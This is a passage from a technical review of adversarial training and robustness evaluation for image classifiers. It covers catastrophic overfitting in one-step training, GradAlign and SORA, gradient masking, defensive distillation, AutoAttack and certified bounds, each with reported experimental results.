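| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

Examples made on the adversarially trained network also fooled other networks less often. Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on them, compared with 39.2% on examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, as well as teaching the network to classify them correctly.

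Tramèr and colleagues also designed a one-step attack that starts with a random move. It spends half the budget on moving every value up or down at random, then spends the other half on a gradient step from the new point:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ − (ε/2) · sign(∇J(x′, y_LL))

The next table compares its error rates with those of the plain one-step attack and an attack that takes two gradient steps of ε/2.

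| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% without extra gradient computations. For the first step, a random direction even worked better than the gradient at the original image. On the Inception-ResNet, two gradient steps still did slightly better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

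The random step made the attack stronger on all five networks in the experiment, including those with ordinary training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start weakened its one-step attack, so a random start does not always make an attack a better test.

### Borrowing examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial training examples come from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by changing its own gradient.

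Ensemble training reduced the gradient masking and helped against black-box attacks. The worst error rate over 20 transferred attacks was 51.2% for an ordinary Inception v3, 40.8% after one-step adversarial training and about 34% after ensemble training. But iterative attacks with access to the weights still succeeded about as often as before, as did the attack with a random first step.

Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough to prevent false robustness either. On MNIST, a network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of adversarial examples from the attack used in training, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD.

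### Catastrophic overfitting

On CIFAR-10, the failure can happen suddenly partway through training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one ResNet-18 with FGSM for 30 epochs. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

The network overfits to the single-step attack, and PGD fools it even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training images but worse on new ones. Overfitting to the attack doesn't show up in accuracy on clean images. Over five training runs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks finished with an average accuracy of 85.16% on clean images and 0.02% under PGD.

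The collapse coincides with the sudden fall in gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point near it. Alignment starts high, at 0.85 in the ResNet-18. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and very many filters. FGSM therefore works well on the network at the start of training, but FGSM training later changes the network so that it no longer does.

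The same collapse occurred in a network with a single layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, attempts to find individual filters responsible for the collapse failed.

More steps do not always prevent the collapse. *Mind the box* (2021) describes it in a network trained with a 10-step attack under an L1 limit, where each step changed only 1% of the values. The network resisted that attack but failed completely against a stronger one with 100 steps. Changing 5% of the values per step prevented the collapse. The collapse happens when the training attack stops finding harmful changes, most commonly because it takes only one step.

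Researchers are still working on the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a particular label. In this account, the network responds to the attack's pattern instead of the image's content, much as in label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift.

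### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work on CIFAR-10 if each attack began at a random point anywhere in the box of permitted changes. Their results for a budget of 8/255, on a single graphics card, were:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
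| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its FGSM-trained model had about the same accuracy under attack as the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had originally reported for PGD training, with another network and a weaker test. But in the paper's own table, PGD training with the same time-saving techniques was 4.6 points better, though FGSM training took over 80% less time.

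On MNIST, the robustness from FGSM training was real. Wong and colleagues tested two small networks with a method that checks every permitted change instead of searching for a harmful one. They proved that no change within ε = 0.1 could fool the FGSM-trained network on 96.8% of the test images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network.

They suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this explanation after their experiment with PGD examples pushed to the corners of the box, which worked just as well in training. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the change smaller. After a random start and a step of α, clipped to the budget, the typical L2 size of the change to an image with d values is

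√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about the same as moving every value by 7/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. Training collapsed with α = 16/255, where every value ends at the edge of its range, so the formula gives the full 8/255.

They tested the idea by using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with full-size FGSM steps. Shorter steps are therefore enough to explain the random start's benefit at this budget.

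Adding a random start to FGSM training does not prevent robustness from collapsing at larger perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, the random start extended the range in which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it was already zero at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but training with a random start collapsed at 6/255, with 0.1% accuracy compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs enough to know how reliable this reversal is.

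### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

Here η is a random change within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and grows as they diverge. It directly discourages the bending that makes FGSM fail.

The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, without early stopping. The robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

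| Training attack | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| 2-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign was the only one-step method that worked at 16/255, where it came within 4.4 points of 10-step PGD. Even 2-step PGD collapsed in some runs at that budget. GradAlign is harder to justify at 8/255, where 2-step PGD was slightly more robust. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training because it has to differentiate through the gradients, while 2-step PGD needs only about one and a half times as many gradient computations as FGSM.

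The best λ also depends on the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. They chose these values using the test sets, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

### Adapting the step to the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse partly to training with one fixed step size. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had found something similar in 2016. Training with a fixed ε made networks robust only to that value, so they drew ε at random.

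SORA adjusts the step according to how much the loss curves. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p = sign(g) the direction of the step, and g′ the gradient at its end. The ratio

v = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the beginning. It is 1 if the loss rises in a straight line, 0 if the step ends at a peak, and negative if the step goes past the peak. If the loss follows a quadratic curve, the best step is the current one divided by 1 − v. SORA uses a fixed numerator instead:

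α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

and takes the upper limit, 2ε, whenever v is 1 or more. With ε = 8/255, a v of 0 gives a step of about 5/255, a v of 0.5 gives about 10/255, and any v above 0.68 gives the limit of 16/255.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes most of it to update the weights. SORA keeps a running average of v and uses it for the next batch. It then starts at a random point and draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value. It does not clip the result to the budget, so a value can move by up to 3ε during training.

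The cosine similarity between the same two gradients can give early warning of a collapse. In one FGSM training run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA on six datasets with the same settings. The table shows results at 8/255 for two of them, PathMNIST (medical images) and ImageNet-100. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, a standard combination of white-box and black-box attacks. N-FGSM and AAER are earlier one-step methods.

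| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On PathMNIST, removing SORA's adaptive step cut accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used the largest permitted step, so adapting it made very little difference.

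Teymourian and colleagues claim the highest robust accuracy for SORA only among single-step methods, and they treat 10-step PGD training as an upper bound, so these results do not show that SORA matches multi-step training. On PathMNIST, SORA's accuracy was about ten points lower under AutoAttack than under 10-step PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look considerably more robust.

### Training against sparse attacks

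One-step training is harder when the attack is limited by the number of pixels it can change. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* trained CIFAR-10 networks on Sparse-PGD examples and tested them with a strong set of sparse attacks limited to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% when the training attack took 20 steps and 0.0% when it took one.

Training with a pixel limit fails differently from training with an L∞ limit. Kim and colleagues found L∞-trained networks that an attacker could fool by taking a shorter step in the FGSM direction. Shortening the step does not work under a pixel limit. The table shows results for a network trained with a 20-pixel limit, at points along the straight line from the clean image to the one-step sparse example.

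| Share of the full change | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy never falls below 69% on this line, but stronger sparse attacks, which change different pixels, reduce it to zero. Random starts, GradAlign and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient because they do not correct the choice of pixels. SORA was not part of this comparison, but it also adjusts only the size of the change. Allowing more pixels to change during training improved the choice of pixels but made training unstable. With 120 pixels, accuracy on clean images fell to 32.5%, and robust accuracy was still zero.

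Sparse adversarial training is also unstable because the most harmful set of pixels can change completely after a small update to the weights. On a CIFAR-10 image, two L∞ changes of 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart in L2, while two 20-pixel changes can be 11 apart if they use different pixels. The paper proves that a larger distance allows a larger jump in the gradient used to update the weights.

The paper's remedy is to smooth the loss by using soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the correct one, and a loss function that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. A balancing loss of this kind had already raised robust accuracy with one-step training from 0.0% to 31.0%, but it gave 61.7% with 20 steps. The paper reports that the full method prevents the collapse and greatly narrows the gap to multi-step training.

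### What one-step training achieves now

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 training methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. Every method in the table except the plain version of PGD training uses weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights from training.

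| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

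The best one-step methods scored within half a point of PGD training and took about 40% as long to train. FGSM-RS-CS, which combines a random start with measures that make training converge more smoothly, took about a quarter as long as PGD training and scored 1.9 points lower. Plain FGSM scored above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training.

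Pan and Yao say that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the one-step methods surpass only the version of PGD training without weight averaging, which is not an equal comparison. One of these methods, LIET, removes label information during training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it slightly outperformed PGD with weight averaging (19.9% against 19.8%), again in 40% of the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

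Testing with PGD alone still overstates the robustness of some one-step methods. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the one-step method LIET scored 56.0% and PGD training with weight averaging scored 54.2%, but LIET scored lower of the two under AutoAttack. SSAT, another one-step method, dropped from 51.5% under PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

One-step methods can also be unreliable. NuAT had the best CIFAR-10 result of these methods but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with weight averaging reached 26.9%. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one of its three runs collapsed. Checking for a collapse during training takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch after each pass through the data.

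## What surviving an attack shows about a classifier

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one choice of settings, did not find such a change. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a proof that no permitted change can succeed gives a lower bound. The true robust accuracy on a set of images therefore can't be higher than the robust accuracy measured with an attack on those images. A weak attack still gives a correct upper bound, but that bound may be far above the true value.

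Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that a defender's task is harder than an attacker's, because the defender has to show that no attack can work, while the attacker needs only one that does.

### An example with 100 images

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, FGSM fools it on 40 of them and PGD fools it on 55. A sparse attack that may change 20 pixels by any amount fools it on 70.

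An evaluator can report that robust accuracy on these images is at most 45% at 8/255 and at most 30% with 20 changed pixels. FGSM's 60% is also a valid upper bound, but PGD gives a tighter one. The L∞ bound may be below 45%, because the two attacks need not succeed on the same images. If FGSM worked on three images where PGD failed, the two together fooled the classifier on 58 images, and the bound is 42%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way, taking the most harmful attack for each image and then averaging over the images.

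The evaluator cannot conclude that the sparse attack is stronger than PGD, because the two budgets allow different changes. With a limit of five pixels, the sparse attack might have succeeded on only 20 images. An average of the three accuracies would not measure accuracy against any actual attacker. If an attacker may choose either kind of change, robust accuracy is at most 30%, and it would be zero if PGD succeeded on all 30 images that survived the sparse attack.

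These bounds are certain only for the 100 images tested. For other images of the same kind, an estimate of 45% from 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The altered images also have to be valid. An attack usually treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an altered image as a success only if it still works after rounding. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which made little difference when FGSM changed values by 0.1.

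### The case of defensive distillation

Several of JSMA's inventors also proposed a defence, called defensive distillation, and used JSMA to test it. The defence adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

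1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

Learning from probabilities instead of single labels was meant to stop the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. In the first results on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

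Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with T = 100. The earlier attacks failed, as expected, but their own three attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a random target class.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
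| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ changes had to be about 80% larger. Even so, an L∞ change of 0.023 is less than 6/255, and there was nothing like a fall in success from 91% to 0.5%. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. JSMA's success again fell quickly, but the size of the change their L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

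### Why both versions of JSMA failed

In training, the softmax function divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, the sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The distilled network is therefore so confident that its softmax derivatives usually round to zero, and JSMA-F then cannot rank the pixels. The published tests of distillation used JSMA-F.

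JSMA-Z also failed, even though it uses the logits, whose derivatives do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack treating every logit as equally important. They argue that larger logits make the problem worse, because slight variations in the logits of classes with no chance of being predicted can lead the attack to reject every pixel.

This explanation seems incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 would also multiply both effects in JSMA-Z's score by 100, without changing their signs or the ranking of the pixels. The attack would make the same choices as before, so distillation must also have changed how the logits respond relative to one another.

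An attacker who knows about the defence can divide the logits by T before computing the loss. This restores the vanishing gradients, so the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues works again. FGSM still failed after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who made the change but relied on FGSM would still have concluded that the defence worked.

Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. At κ = 20, nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary networks. Transfer to the distilled network required κ = 40, at which every example succeeded. They recommend testing any defence this way, because the attack can succeed even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

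### Warning signs of masked gradients

Other defences besides distillation have also failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budget each paper had set.

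One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), this cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 80% to 30%. A PGD-trained model without the encoding kept 47%. In the original evaluation, examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack should have lowered it at least as far but didn't, which suggested that the attack was too weak.

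Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step, which reflects only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step of an iterative attack, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same perturbation budget.

A third defence randomly resized and padded each image, much as the input diversity attack does. Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although the defence's inventors had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible.

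From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that gradients may be masked:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

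Each sign describes something that could not happen if the attack were working well. For example, a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so the white-box attack should succeed at least as often. An attacker with no limit on the change can replace the picture with one from another class, so an unlimited attack should always succeed.

The signs show only that the attack has a problem, and the cause may not be the classifier. In Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments, PGD was less effective than FGSM because its steps were too short to use the full perturbation budget. An evaluator who sees one of these signs should first check the attack's settings.

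The absence of these signs is even weaker evidence. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step examples did not show the first sign, since iterative attacks did far better than one-step attacks, yet its gradient was badly misleading at the original image. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise. Some masked gradients produce none of these signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

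### Robustness in one norm and in another

Even a perfect attack would measure robustness only to the changes its budget allows. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks on PGD examples in one norm and tested them in three. They used a wide range of attacks, most with ten restarts. The last column shows a network they trained on all three norms together.

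| Test | L∞ training | L2 training | L1 training | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| No attack | 83.3% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| L∞, 0.03 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% | 48.0% |
| L2, 0.5 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| L1, 12 | 16.0% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.0% |
| Worst of all attacks | 15.6% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| **MNIST** | | | | |
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
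| L∞, 0.3 | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 62.7% |
| L2, 2.0 | 13.6% | 69.2% | 38.5% | 67.9% |
| L1, 10 | 4.2% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Worst of all attacks | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The MNIST network with L∞ training kept 90.3% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 4.2% under L1 attacks. The L1 tests include two sparse attacks, and the L1 budget allows any change to ten pixel values, since each value can change by at most 1. But the budget also allows changes that are not sparse, so 4.2% may understate the network's resistance to purely sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu tested that resistance more directly by using purely sparse attacks, one of which, Sparse-RS, reduced a CIFAR-10 network with L∞ training to 6.7% accuracy.

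Robustness in one norm implies some robustness in another, but usually too little to matter. No single value can move by more than the L2 size of the whole change, so a CIFAR-10 network that resists every L∞ change of up to 8/255 also resists every L2 change of up to 0.031. The L2 budget in the table is 16 times as large. A sparse attack that turns one black value white makes an L∞ change of 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit, so the L∞ result gives no guarantee against it.

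When each norm has its own budget, a classifier that survives L2 attacks can still fail under L∞ attacks. The MNIST network with L2 training kept 69.2% accuracy under L2 attacks but 0.4% under L∞ attacks. Carlini and Wagner had advised defenders to concentrate on L2 because a defence that stops their L2 attack should stop their other attacks too. Their reasoning may hold for a defence that prevents adversarial examples of any size.

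On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that networks trained against L∞ attacks learn filters that act as thresholds. These filters can block any change too small to turn a blank pixel into ink, so they defend well against L∞ changes of 0.3 but not against a pixel that goes from black to white. Networks with many of these filters also resisted L1 and L2 attacks much better when the attacks used gradients than when they didn't, which is a sign of gradient masking.

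Training on several norms makes robustness more even across them. At each step, Maini and colleagues' training attack computes one candidate step per norm, moves each candidate back inside its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Under the worst of all attacks, this method reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 34.9% and 42.1% for running the three attacks separately and training on the worst result. It lowered L∞ accuracy by under three points on CIFAR-10 but by almost 28 on MNIST.

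### AutoAttack and its four parts

Researchers who test their own defence usually choose the attack's settings too, and poor choices make the defence look better. Carlini and other researchers published a checklist for evaluations in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. They designed AutoAttack in 2020 to need no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

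- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes, with a different loss, for 100 steps each.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, aimed at the same number of classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

No fixed step size suits every network, so Auto-PGD checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. The long first stage lets the attack explore the whole box before it concentrates on one region.

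The new loss deals with the problem that defeated JSMA-F. Its basic, untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the true class's logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a defence cannot weaken the attack simply by making the logits larger.

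Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that make no random choices. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the original paper had used PGD with 180 restarts and reported an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and for defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The budget is about 8/255 throughout.

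| Robust accuracy | Mądry and colleagues | Pang's group | Xiao's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

With the cross-entropy loss alone, Pang's network would have seemed about twice as robust as the PGD-trained one, although its true robust accuracy was zero. On Xiao's network, the black-box attack beat all three white-box attacks, which is the second warning sign. The four attacks agree much more closely on the PGD-trained network. This agreement would be expected if the gradients are useful, but it does not prove that the 44% figure is correct.

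Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Its fixed settings prevent a defender from weakening it, but they also prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence. Someone designs an adaptive attack after seeing the complete defence, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. They add that if the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version. In their view, a classifier is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

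### Closing the gap from below

Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while verification methods give a certified lower bound. A verification method proves for particular images that no permitted change can alter the label, and the lower bound is the share of images with such a proof.

For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, verification gives a lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and accuracy under AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%. The model's robustness is therefore unknown on only about 64 of the 10,000 test images. The original paper had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, so AutoAttack narrowed the gap between the bounds from 3.06 to 0.64 percentage points.

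Such a narrow gap is unusual. Proofs are much harder to obtain than attacks, and in 2020 the models with proofs were not competitive with adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. An image without a proof may still be safe, so a low certified figure doesn't show that a classifier is weak.

A theorem also applies only if the trained network meets its conditions. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that a classifier is robust within a certain distance if the network before it never stretches distances by more than a factor L. They encourage this property in training by checking random pairs of nearby points. With their chosen L, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit, so they describe the classifier's robustness as empirical, not certified.

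### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual reference. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, which ranks models by robust accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 validation images, which gives a margin of error of up to three percentage points.

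Standard attacks also leave some evaluation problems unresolved. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing tool, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also describes flawed tests of diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. These tests ran the random cleaning process only once or computed its gradients incorrectly, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

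*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) focuses on the attacks themselves, because inconsistent tests can distort a model's apparent robustness. It refers to AttackBench, which now has a continuously updated leaderboard of attack implementations. An evaluator can use the leaderboard to choose an attack that has done well on other models, but that attack may not do as well against a new kind of defence.

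*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) first compares two kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD alone, rather than the full AutoAttack. Results from a single part of AutoAttack can be very misleading, as they were for Pang's network.

Wang's main test is more demanding. The defence classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and it builds those examples partly from the network's own predictions. This process has jumps that make gradients unreliable, so Wang attacks several substitutes with usable gradients, including the undefended network, and looks for the worst result. The defender designed this adaptive attack, and other researchers may still find a stronger one.

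### The case for a cheap test

AutoAttack runs 1,900 steps across its three white-box attacks and 5,000 black-box queries on an image that survives all of it, while FGSM computes a single gradient. The best argument for starting with FGSM, made by Khan and colleagues, is that a model that fails against it cannot be robust in any meaningful sense. They used FGSM, PGD with one random start and the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, but not AutoAttack. At ε = 0.20 on MNIST, their best model kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under PGD, so FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 28 points.

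Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) show in *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study, how much the error depends on the attack budget. They attacked a small MNIST network with 98.63% accuracy on clean images.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
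| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The two attacks give similar survival rates when almost every image survives and when almost none does. In between, where an accurate figure matters most, FGSM's survival rate is up to 28 points higher than PGD's. Some of the PGD rates are probably too high as well, because 20 steps of 0.01 are too few to use the larger budgets fully.

Screening with FGSM doesn't weaken an evaluation if the evaluator then runs a stronger attack on every image that survives. But it saves little computation. Doldo and colleagues found that most of PGD's computation goes to the images that resist attack, which FGSM cannot screen out.

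Relying on FGSM as the final test is dangerous because a network that collapses during FGSM training can score 87% under FGSM and zero under PGD. Someone who chose between models by their FGSM accuracy might pick the worst one. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) comes close to this situation, though its models make predictions from patient data, not images. The audit combines FGSM robustness with three other measures in one weighted score, and some of the models it tests were trained on FGSM examples. A good result for those models may reflect only resistance to the training attack, and the weighted score could hide a complete failure under PGD.

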